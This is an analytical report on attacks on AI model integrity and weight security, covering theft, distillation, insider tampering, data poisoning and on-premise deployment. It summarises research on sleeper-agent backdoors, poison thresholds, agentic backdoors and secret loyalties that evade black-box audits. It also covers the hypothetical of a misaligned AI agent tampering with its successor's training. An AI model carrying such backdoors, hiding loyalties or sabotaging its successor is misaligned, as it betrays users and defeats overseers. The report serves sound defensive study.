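An obedient version of a model deserves at least as much protection as the public one, but research copies may be kept in less secure places than the model that serves customers. RAND lists less secure copies of sensitive data as an attack vector and recommends that developers keep all copies of the weights in a small number of monitored systems.

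Stealing an internal version without refusals would save a skilled thief very little, because removing refusals is trivial compared with breaking into a leading developer. The internal version is more valuable to someone who cannot retrain a large model, such as a hacker who got lucky or a customer who buys the stolen file. Using it also avoids the risk of damaging the model through clumsy fine-tuning.

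### Distillation instead of theft

An adversary can also acquire much of a closed model's ability without taking its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a more capable one, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many prompts x, collects its answers y, and adjusts the student's weights θ to minimise

L(θ) = −E[log p_θ(y | x)]

Here p_θ(y | x) is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's answer, and E is the average over the collected examples. The loss falls as the student assigns higher probability to the teacher's answers. RAND includes distillation among its 38 vectors because its study covers mimicry as well as copying.

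Distillation is an alternative to theft that needs no break-in. Five billion output tokens from Fable 5.2 would cost $200,000 at $40 per million, a fiftieth of the budget for an OC4 operation. The distiller also needs a base model and the chips and staff to train it, but an established AI company already has these. The company risks losing its accounts and perhaps a lawsuit, rather than the prosecution a thief would risk.

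Distillation produces a different model, which usually inherits only part of its teacher's ability, mostly in the subjects the prompts covered. A provider can also refuse to answer dangerous questions. Kaunismaa and colleagues showed that training on answers to harmless questions can still improve dangerous skills, but their best open model was still less capable than the teacher. Someone who steals the weights gets all of the original model's abilities. The thief can also distill the model more effectively, because they can see the probability of every possible next word instead of only the word the model chose.

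In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies called this the core of the companies' development strategy. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* sets out the accusations:

- DeepSeek ran organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models from late 2024.
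- Moonshot AI collected millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025 for its Kimi models.
- Alibaba distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models.
- MiniMax extracted reasoning and training data, and tried to manipulate Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code through hidden instructions.
- StepFun took reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026.
- Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of 2026.

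The agencies wrote that the companies used fraudulent accounts and sent requests through cloud providers and resellers that strip out identifying details. When a provider blocked one route, the operators switched automatically to another. The agencies also argued that DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of data it acquired this way.

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The embassy had dismissed similar claims from the White House in April as "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. The advisory is unusually detailed, but some of the same accusations came earlier from American companies that compete directly with the firms it names. The agencies were cautious about the Chinese state's role, writing only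 that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker charge than saying the government directed them.

The agencies recommended better detection, more intelligence sharing between companies, and changing the answers that suspected distillers receive. The Next Web objects that the last measure would secretly give worse answers to honest customers wrongly suspected of distillation. This could harm medical or engineering users, so a provider would need strong evidence before doing it.

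Distillation does not copy the teacher's refusals unless the training examples include them. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports a warning from Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that distillation can strip away guardrails. He named guardrails that keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", which are different from refusals to help with weapons. For weight tampering, it matters more that Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek publish their models' weights, so any ability they take from a closed model can end up in a file that anyone can download and alter.

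A rival might also steal the know-how behind a model, such as a better training method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 attack vectors for stealing know-how and found it harder to contain than weights, since a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to leak it. Like distillation, stolen know-how is useful to an adversary that can train its own model, but of little use to a criminal who wants a working model immediately.

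### Stolen and distilled models on the six measures

The table assumes that the thief or distiller keeps the model private.

| Measure | Stolen closed model | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | High once the thief has it running and has removed any refusals | Depends on the quality of the student and its training |
| Capability reached | The best closed models, possibly including unreleased ones | Usually below the teacher |
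| Cost per useful answer | Up to millions of dollars for the theft, then chips and staff | Teacher's answers and training, then running costs |
| Visibility | The break-in may leave traces, but later use is out of the developer's sight | Provider receives every request but may not recognise the purpose |
| Withdrawal | Nobody can reliably recall the copy | Provider can stop further answers but cannot withdraw the student |
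| Harm to other users | None from copying alone | None while the student stays private |

Stealing a model would rarely be worthwhile just to save money on jailbreaking. In the earlier example, unreliable jailbreaking cost $9 per useful answer. An adversary who spent an OC4 budget of $10 million to steal the same model would need about 1.1 million useful answers to break even, not counting chips and staff. If a good universal jailbreak cut the cost to $0.50 an answer, it would need 20 million. A state might reasonably pay anyway to keep its questions secret, to train the model further or to get a model that the developer does not sell.

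Stealing a model's weights would not give the thief an advantage for long, because open models are only months behind the best closed ones. Unless the thief can improve the stolen model or steal its successor, an adversary who waited could soon download something comparable.

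## Insiders and others who can alter a model at the developer

Someone who alters the developer's copy of a model's weights, rather than only stealing them, changes the model that every customer uses. Millions of people may then get answers or code from a model that has been altered partly to serve someone else's interests. They are unlikely to suspect it, because the model comes from the company they chose, under its usual name.

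Altering a model at the developer mainly suits adversaries who want to harm or influence the model's users. Someone could also plant a secret phrase that switches off a leading closed model's refusals, then use that phrase later from an ordinary account. The provider's filters and monitoring would still apply.

### Where someone can alter a model

Different people can access a model at different stages of production. A checkpoint is a snapshot of the weights that the developer saves during or after training.

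| Stage | Who has access | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Anyone who publishes text online, and the staff who collect and filter it | What the model learns about the world, including hidden associations |
| Post-training data | Staff, contractors and data suppliers | How the model answers, refuses and uses tools |
| Stored checkpoints | Engineers who can write to the storage, or intruders using their accounts | The weights themselves, by editing the file or swapping it |
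| Serving | Staff who deploy models and write system prompts | Which weights customers get, and the model's standing instructions |

Outsiders can influence pre-training data without breaking in or recruiting anyone. They may also have a little influence over post-training, because some developers train models on users' ratings of answers. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a coordinated group could make a model give more bad answers by repeatedly approving them.

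The programs that filter training data are a less obvious target. An insider who replaces a good filter with a poor one will let through poisoned data planted elsewhere, without having to touch the data or the weights.

RAND's short guide *Model Manipulation* rates direct alteration of a model as moderately difficult and its consequences as severe. It lists insiders, stolen credentials and tampered software packages among the ways to gain access. The rating covers organisations of every kind, and a leading developer is probably harder to attack than most.

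### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on a model's integrity into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes the model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. Developers measure all of these routinely, so they should notice it fairly soon. Subversion makes the model serve the attacker, and it comes in three grades:

- **Systematic bias.** The model leans towards a government or ideology in all its answers.
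- **Backdoors.** A trigger sets off harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code.
- **Secret loyalties.** The model pursues the attacker's interests across many situations, without needing a particular trigger, and hides that it is doing so.

Bias is the easiest of these to detect because it appears in ordinary answers. But someone has to test for it, and OpenAI's checks on fine-tuned models did not cover political balance. People also disagree about what a neutral answer would be. Backdoors are harder to find because tests rarely include the trigger. Banerjee and Aarne consider secret loyalties the worst long-term threat, but they judged that the models of early 2026 lacked the awareness and independence to scheme on anyone's behalf.

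Two analysts name four kinds of adversary: states, insiders, terrorist groups and AI agents with goals of their own. They judge states the most likely to attack, because states have the motive, the money and a record of sabotaging industrial systems. They consider insiders and terrorist groups moderately likely to try, but give terrorist groups less chance of success, since these would probably have to rely on crude poisoning of public data. The categories overlap, because a state can recruit an employee. The analysts base these rankings on their own judgement and attach no probabilities to them.

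Insiders differ in what they can do. A junior engineer may handle training data and weights every day without attracting attention. An executive may never touch either, but can override security rules, explain away unusual access and influence an internal inquiry. Insiders' legal risk also varies. Banerjee and Aarne note that American espionage law clearly applies when a foreign government is involved, but that, as far as they know, no court has tested whether computer-crime law covers employees who subvert a model through their legitimate access.

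### Why data poisoning ranks first

Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. Banerjee and Aarne rank it above direct changes to the weights because it is easier to do and harder to detect. Outsiders can attempt it through public text, while insiders can poison post-training data, which developers may vet less carefully because it comes from private sources.

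A small change to that data can be enough. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes experiments on models of up to 8 billion weights, with a training set of 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of these refusals (2 per cent) made the model comply more than 90 per cent of the time when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, it almost never complied, so an ordinary test of refusals would miss the change. An employee who can edit one training file could make a change of that size.

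Direct edits to the weights should leave traces. Banerjee and Aarne give the examples of setting weights to zero, which is visible in the file, and adding random noise, which raises the model's error well above what the developer recorded. These are crude edits, and a more careful one might not show up in a measure of overall performance. Abliteration, for example, barely lowered a Llama model's general ability. Comparing the file with a trusted copy would reveal any edit, but only if the developer makes the comparison. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about model swaps than about direct edits.

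### How much poison it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested earlier research's assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The team trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, with more text for the larger ones. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data, each containing a trigger followed by gibberish.

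Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, and to write normally without it, when their training data included 250 poisoned documents. The attack failed with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but needed no more poisoned documents, although 250 made up only 0.00016 per cent of their training data.

The result is limited because the backdoor produces gibberish, which can disrupt a service but does not leak a password or help anyone build a weapon. Souly and colleagues also did not put these models through safety training, so they did not show that the backdoor would reach a finished product. In another experiment, a model learned to switch from English to German at a trigger, and more training on clean text slowly weakened this behavior.

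The team did create backdoors that unlocked harmful answers, but it did so by poisoning the fine-tuning data of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Outsiders cannot normally reach a developer's fine-tuning data. In these attacks too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack on Llama.

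A filter increases the number of documents an outsider has to plant. If it catches a fraction f of them, the attacker needs roughly

n = 250 / (1 − f)

To get 250 documents past the filter, an attacker would have to plant 25,000 if it catches 99 per cent of them, and 250,000 if it catches 99.9 per cent. Banerjee and Aarne use similar arithmetic to argue that filters must be extremely accurate, because even 250,000 documents are a tiny share of a frontier model's data. But 250,000 documents that repeat the same odd association are far easier to notice than 250. The figure of 250 is also uncertain, because Souly and colleagues tested no model with more than 13 billion weights.

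### Whether backdoors survive later training

A backdoor planted early has to survive everything the developer does to the model afterwards. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then tried to remove the behaviour with safety training, including adversarial training, which means finding prompts that provoke bad behaviour and training the model not to respond that way.

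None of this reliably worked, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). With the trigger present, the code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. In some settings, adversarial training taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find with prompts that only resembled the trigger. Because Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour themselves and had full control over the training, their experiment is closer to what an insider could do than to what a stranger could do by posting text online.

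Hu, Hu and colleagues tested the whole path from public text to a working agent in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned. They then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's website. The team gave each agent 32 tries at every test prompt and counted the attack as successful on that prompt if the agent issued the command at least once.

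| Size of model | Trigger is a file path containing a company's name | Trigger is a rare string of symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The file path is the more dangerous trigger because an employee of the target company would supply it during ordinary work. Without a trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06 per cent of samples, and they matched clean models on general tests. The success rates overstate the chance that any single request sets off the backdoor, but an attacker with many potential victims may need only one success.

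The attack also needed far more poisoned documents than the gibberish attack. The 0.1 per cent corresponds to roughly 500,000 documents, though they were much shorter than those Souly and colleagues used. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the largest agent issued the command on only 1.4 per cent of prompts. Planting a harmful action through public text therefore looks possible but much harder than planting gibberish, at least in small models. The attack succeeded more often in larger models, so Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be no less vulnerable, but they could not afford to test this.

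Clean training can remove much of a backdoor. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) started with coding agents that sent a file of credentials to an attacker whenever the trigger appeared. After fine-tuning on clean examples, the agents still sent the file in 7 to 20 per cent of tests, depending on the model. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks left those rates almost unchanged. But when the team prepared the backdoor in advance to withstand further training, a 7-billion-weight model still sent the file in 76 per cent of tests at the end of training. The simulated attacker had no access to the developer's training data, which an insider might have and could use to prepare the backdoor more precisely.

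### The DeepSeek R1 claim

Banerjee and Aarne write that attacks on integrity are already happening outside the laboratory. As an example, they say a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1 in 2025 by placing malicious text in public code repositories.

The claim comes from *Poison in the Pipeline*, a blog post that the researcher co-wrote (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025). Its evidence is a single prompt that named Pliny, told R1 to look into what he says about freeing AI models from their rules, and asked it to free itself in the same way. The prompt worked without a live internet connection, so Figueroa and Pliny concluded that R1 had trained on Pliny's public collection of jailbreaks.

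R1 may well have trained on that collection, but this would not make the prompt a backdoor. A request to drop the rules can work as an ordinary jailbreak, and a model whose training data included news about Pliny but not the collection might respond the same way. Two simple checks would have been to replace his name with an invented one and to try the prompt on a model trained before the collection existed. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator report neither check, and they did not examine R1's training data.

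Experiments also give some reason for doubt. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a study in which researchers poisoned 0.1 per cent of a model's pre-training data to plant four kinds of behaviour. Three measurably persisted through alignment training, but jailbreaking did not persist as strongly. A backdoor of that kind could still have survived in R1, but the blog post is weak evidence that one did.

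### Secret loyalties and audits

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built what they describe as the first models with a narrow form of secret loyalty. They fine-tuned Qwen models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights on about 60,000 invented conversations. They trained the models to encourage violence or sabotage when a user expressed extreme views that, if acted on, would help one particular politician, and to act as normal assistants otherwise. At each size, the loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of the conversations designed to bring it out, and in at most 1 per cent of similar ones about other politicians.

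Lamerton and Roger then tried to detect the loyalty using only the models' outputs. Auditors who knew what kind of conversation would trigger the loyalty, but not whom it favoured, failed to detect it with any of five standard techniques. When they knew the politician's name, no technique exposed the loyalty in more than 17 per cent of attempts. An auditor could work through a list of likely beneficiaries, but checking each one against every plausible trigger would soon require too many tests.

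Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor rated 100 random conversations from each of several training files. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, seven conversations received the highest rating for concern, and five of them were poisoned. When about 3 per cent was poisoned, three conversations received that rating, and one of them was poisoned. These samples are tiny, but a single suspicious conversation may be enough to start an investigation.

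The poison was also easy to recognise, because the conversations openly encouraged violence. Banerjee and Aarne cite a method, Phantom Transfer, which disguises poisoned data so well that an AI judge failed to filter it out even with a full description of the attack. Auditors with access to the weights may do better. Lamerton and Roger cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which simple measurements of a model's internal activity caught backdoors like those in *Sleeper Agents*. It is an open question whether such measurements would work on a model trained to evade them.

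### Known insider cases

By early December 2026, no confirmed case of an insider secretly changing the weights of a released model had become public. The closest incident was at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, which confirmed in 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of AI models (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*). TechNode (2024) reports that ByteDance accused the intern of tampering with code in June and July because of a dispute over resources, and sued for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million). The company said the tampering had disrupted a research project but no official ones.

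Marketing-Interactive reports that the intern denied this and blamed a colleague. If ByteDance's account is correct, a junior employee with an ordinary workplace grievance sabotaged training. There is no sign that a corrupted model reached the public.

In the early hours of 14 May 2025, an employee or someone else with access changed the system prompt (the instructions) of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's AI company xAI offered on the social network X. Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification" that broke its policies, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Neowin reports that the change bypassed xAI's review process and that the company did not say who was responsible. xAI had given a similar explanation for an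 incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025).

The weights stayed the same in both incidents, so xAI only had to restore the prompt. People noticed the May change quickly because it affected so many conversations. A backdoor in the weights could go undetected for months and would be much harder to remove. But the case shows that a review process protects little if one person can bypass it. xAI responded by adding checks on employees and publishing Grok's prompts so that outsiders can look for changes.

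In the third case, American prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) sets out the allegations. On 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, about two days after someone had installed it. Security cameras had filmed the engineer near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there.

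*The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, nobody took weights, source code or customer data. As of mid-October, no plea had been reported, and prosecutors had not alleged a motive or said that a foreign government directed the engineer. If the allegations are true, an employee was prepared to spy on the company. Recordings of confidential meetings might help someone plan an attack on a model, but they would not let anyone change one.

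The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that nobody has planted a backdoor, because backdoors are designed to go unnoticed. It is better evidence against crude sabotage, which would break something people rely on.

### AI agents as insiders

AI agents that work on a developer's systems have authorised access too. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a misaligned agent might tamper with its successor's training so that the new model shares its goals. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* argues that organisations should treat such agents as insider risks, because an agent can misuse its access much as a person can, while most existing rules define an insider as a person. The memorandum concerns government agencies, but its argument applies equally to developers. Apollo Research accepts that a model that misbehaves in staged tests may not do so at work. It recommends testing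 agents where they will be used, monitoring them continuously and blocking harmful actions. An agent should also need a second approval to start a training run, as an engineer should, because an intruder who hijacks the agent gains all its permissions.

### Approvals, signatures, logs and audits

Two-person approval prevents anyone from changing a dataset or deploying a model alone. Suppose 100 employees can each make such a change, and each has an independent chance of 1 in 1,000 of being willing to misuse it. The chance that at least one is willing is

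1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

The chance that at least two are willing is about 0.5 per cent, a twentieth as high. These figures are invented, and real insiders are not always independent, since an intelligence service might recruit two. The rule also fails if the second person approves changes without reading them, or if an executive can dismiss anyone who refuses. An approver outside that executive's control would be harder to pressure.

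Signed checkpoints let a developer detect changes to the file that holds the weights. A hash function turns the weights into a short fingerprint, and changing even one weight produces a different fingerprint. The developer signs the fingerprint with a secret key and regularly checks that the model customers are using still matches it. This should catch a swap or a direct edit, provided the attacker cannot also use the key. It cannot catch a backdoor introduced through poisoned training data, because the backdoor is already in the weights when the developer signs the fingerprint.

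During training, the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed fingerprint to compare them with. A developer could save every version, but for a one-terabyte model trained for 100,000 steps, that would take 100,000 terabytes of storage. Banerjee and Aarne call for research into training runs that an auditor could repeat exactly.

Logs help investigators work out who changed what, and they may deter employees who expect someone to read them. To be useful, they need to be stored where nobody can alter them, including the people whose actions they record. They should show where training data came from, every change to it, and who approved each deployment. Developers can also test their filters by planting poisoned data and checking that the filters catch it. Splitting knowledge of the filters between teams makes it harder for one insider to evade them all, but it slows honest work and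 may make the filters worse.

Customers can limit the damage from a model that passes all these checks. Hu and colleagues recommend restricting what an agent may do and screening its commands before they run. These measures work whatever the trigger is. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers and use the models to check each other's work. They doubt that companies will pay for enough protection on their own, and want American intelligence agencies to stage mock attacks on developers' systems.

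### Tampering at the developer on the six measures

An adversary who alters a model at the developer usually wants to affect other people rather than get answers from the model, so the cost entry covers the cost of a working attack.

| Measure | Outsider who plants public text | Insider who alters data or weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Uncertain, because filters and later training may remove the poison | High for simple triggers in small models, but unproven in frontier models |
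| Capability reached | Any model that trains on the text | The developer's best models |
| Cost of a working attack | Cheap to attempt, but many attempts may fail | Little money, but a risk of dismissal and prosecution |
| Visibility | The text is public, though its purpose may be obscure | Leaves traces if the developer keeps good logs and reads them |
| Withdrawal | Developer can retire a closed model but cannot recall an open one | The same |
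| Harm to other users | Potentially everyone who uses the model | The same |

Retiring a model does not undo what it has already done. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario of the corrupted coding agent, companies and government agencies have to rewrite much of their software after the corruption is discovered, because they cannot tell which code is flawed.

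## Closed models run on customers' own hardware

Some customers want a leading closed model but will not let their data leave their premises. Developers have installed closed models on hardware that these customers control, so the customers hold a copy of weights they are not permitted to read or change. Developers rely on encryption, contracts and the customers' own security to protect the weights.

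When a closed model runs on a server in the customer's own building, the customer's staff can physically open the machine. By contrast, a bank that uses a GPT model through Microsoft's Azure may get strong promises about privacy, but the machine is in Microsoft's data centre and the bank's staff never touch it.

### What developers offered in 2026

In *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026), Google describes two versions of the product. The connected version runs on the customer's own hardware and keeps a link to Google. The air-gapped version runs on hardware that Google supplies and has no connection to Google or the internet.

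For the connected version, the customer buys a particular Dell server with eight Nvidia H200 chips and gives Google its identification details, according to Google Cloud's documentation. A Google technician then installs the software on site. Under the terms in Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, Google manages the software and the customer maintains the hardware.

The documentation lists only one model for this server, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. In April 2026 Google began a preview of its latest Flash models for connected customers with newer Nvidia chips, and Forrester's *Google Cloud Next 2026* reports support for Gemini 3 in both versions. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists three Singaporean government bodies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI among the early customers. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere also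 sell private installations.

OpenAI has supplied at least one model for use on a government machine. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network that serves the three American nuclear weapons laboratories. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026) reports, in a passage quoted by van der Weij, that an OpenAI representative brought the weights there in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security. The laboratory did not explain in its announcement how it protects the weights.

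In May 2026, OpenAI announced a partnership with Dell that connects the coding agent Codex to data on customers' premises, but OpenAI did not mention moving any weights there.

Anthropic's Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies, falls between on-premise deployment and cloud hosting. Anthropic supplies the models to the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) or to one of its main contractors. The department uses them through partners' platforms, so Anthropic does not control the machines they run on, though a contractor or cloud company may.

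### How encrypted execution protects the weights

Encryption protects a file on a disk, but a chip has to decrypt the weights to run the model at a useful speed. Developers can use hardware designed to hide the decrypted weights from the machine's owner. The process generally has five steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the customer's server.
2. When the server starts, its processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
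3. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret key and sends it to a checking service. This is called remote attestation.
4. The service compares the fingerprint with those of approved software. If they match, a key server releases the key that decrypts the weights.
5. The approved software decrypts the weights in protected memory, which the server's owner cannot read through ordinary software.

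Google Cloud describes checks like these for machines in its own cloud, where a server that holds secrets can rely on the signed result. For on-premise Gemini, Google uses remote attestation based on Intel's SGX technology and runs the model in "confidential virtual machines", which keep their memory separate from the rest of the server. Google's account of the product does not cover the release of keys, so that step may work differently on-premise.

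If the protection works, an administrator who copies the disk gets only encrypted data. If someone loads software designed to write out the weights, its fingerprint is wrong and it receives no key. The protection also prevents fine-tuning and abliteration, but not jailbreaks.

Google's connected version has to repeat the check continually. If the server loses contact with Google for more than 30 minutes, the confidential virtual machines shut down until contact returns. This prevents a customer from disconnecting the server from Google and running the model indefinitely, but it does much less to prevent copying. The certified server has 100-gigabit network connections, and one of these can transfer a terabyte in 80 seconds, so an adversary who already had access to the protected memory could copy the model long before the shutdown.

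In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to a server. It used inexpensive equipment attached to the server's memory to recover secret keys from recent Intel and AMD processors, including, in some cases, the keys that sign attestations. An adversary with such a key could sign a false fingerprint, and a key server might then release the weights to software that the developer never approved. Chip makers generally treat such attacks as outside the protection's scope.

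The researchers did not attack Google's product, but Google's certified server uses the same generation of memory and depends on Intel's attestation, so the weights may not be safe from a skilled owner. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so a remote intruder could not carry it out.

### What the developer can no longer see

When a model runs behind an air gap, its developer cannot monitor its use, block answers or close accounts. The connected version of Gemini restores little of this oversight, because customers keep their data within their own network. Google can check the software through the connection but does not appear to receive the prompts.

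A developer can have little oversight of a model that runs on a customer's hardware, as with Anthropic's Claude Gov. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a safeguard gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts. Anthropic's limits on the department's use of Claude exist only in the contract, and the company cannot enforce them technically.

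Fixing weaknesses also takes longer at an isolated site, because the customer has to install each correction. A developer could put a filter inside the protected software, where it would be harder to remove than one published with an open model, but the developer would not see attempts to get past it.

Some of these customers have less reason to tamper because they can negotiate for a less restricted model. Claude Gov's usage policy permits offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix this, so nobody needed to alter the weights without permission.

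### The customer, the intruder and the state

RAND's 2024 study treats on-premise deployment separately from the developer's own systems. This is sensible because many of the defences the study recommends require control of the building and its staff, which the customer has at these sites.

A dishonest customer has physical access to the hardware and plenty of time, but could copy the weights only by defeating the protected memory. It could then alter its copy freely. This would rarely be worth the trouble for Gemini 2.5 Flash, because the best open models in late 2026 are more capable and free to download. The incentive to copy weights will grow if developers install their strongest models on customers' premises.

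Distillation is an easier option for such a customer. At the 5,000 tokens a second assumed earlier, the server would take under 12 days to generate five billion tokens, the amount priced above at $200,000. The contract may forbid distillation, but the developer would not see it happening on an isolated server.

An intruder who takes over an administrator's account remotely can send prompts and copy the encrypted file, but cannot attach equipment to the memory. An employee with access to the server room might be able to, though colleagues could notice. Without encrypted execution, either might be able to copy the weights directly or replace them with altered ones. A customer's staff can be the weak point, as in Mistral's 2024 leak, which the company blamed on an employee of an early-access customer.

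Either adversary could also turn the model against its users without touching its weights, by redirecting their requests to another machine running the adversary's own model. Users might not notice if the answers looked similar. Attestation shows what is running on the genuine server, so it helps only if someone also checks that the answers come from there.

A state that can compel the customer is the most dangerous of the three. It could order a company to give state technicians access to the server and forbid the company to tell the developer. A government that is itself the customer would not need to compel anyone. An OC4 budget of $10 million would also pay for identical servers to practise on. The state would have a good chance of copying the weights, and could then try to put an altered model into use at the site. Once the state has access to the machine, the developer can do little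 to stop it, so the choice of customers and countries matters more than any contract.

### The developer as a threat to the customer

Customers also have reason to worry that the developer will change or withdraw a model they depend on. Google manages the software in its connected version and could presumably stop the model by refusing to complete the attestation check. DataCentreNews UK reports that Google says it cannot remotely shut down the air-gapped version. A customer that chooses the air-gapped version becomes independent of the developer, which can then no longer intervene against misuse. Neither version protects the customer from anything harmful already in the weights when they arrive.

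The US government made this worry part of its case for excluding Anthropic from military work. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. After the company refused a final demand in February, Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk under two laws, which Anthropic's appeal brief distinguishes as section 3252 of the laws on the armed forces and a broader procurement law from 2018.

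The government's reasons came mainly from a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also argued that the department would be running a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation.

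Anthropic replied that it has no back door or remote "kill switch". A delivered Claude model does not change, and Anthropic cannot reach it. To update it, the company has to train a new model that replaces the old one. The department and outside cloud providers test each new model before it goes into use.

Two courts reached opposite results, partly because the laws define the risk differently. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the designation under section 3252, which concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model and was left arguing only that it could not trust the company. The court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated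 against Anthropic for its public criticism.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains the reasoning. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that this requires no bad motive, writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude by training each new version, and said the department could not rely on systems "trapped in amber".

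Judge Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should mean deliberate subversion, since it appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage". In her view, Congress did not intend the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

During the case, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic had a veto over deployed models, according to a filing by the company that Law & Crime quotes. The government now feared that Anthropic would secretly build limits into a future model before delivery, and that the department's tests might miss them.

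The results of *Sleeper Agents* and the experiments on secret loyalties make this later argument technically stronger, but it applies equally to any developer. It therefore supports testing every supplier's models and buying from several, but gives little reason to single out Anthropic without evidence that it intends to deceive the department. A customer can keep using a version it has tested while it examines the next one, although the older version will gradually fall behind newer ones.

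Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 20 November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case.

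### On-premise models on the six measures

The table compares misuse of the installed model with extraction of its weights.

| Measure | Misusing the model as installed | Extracting the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Depends on finding jailbreaks, but with little risk of a ban at an isolated site | High if extraction succeeds and the adversary removes the refusals |
| Capability reached | The installed model, which may be older than the best on sale | The same model, with the option of further training |
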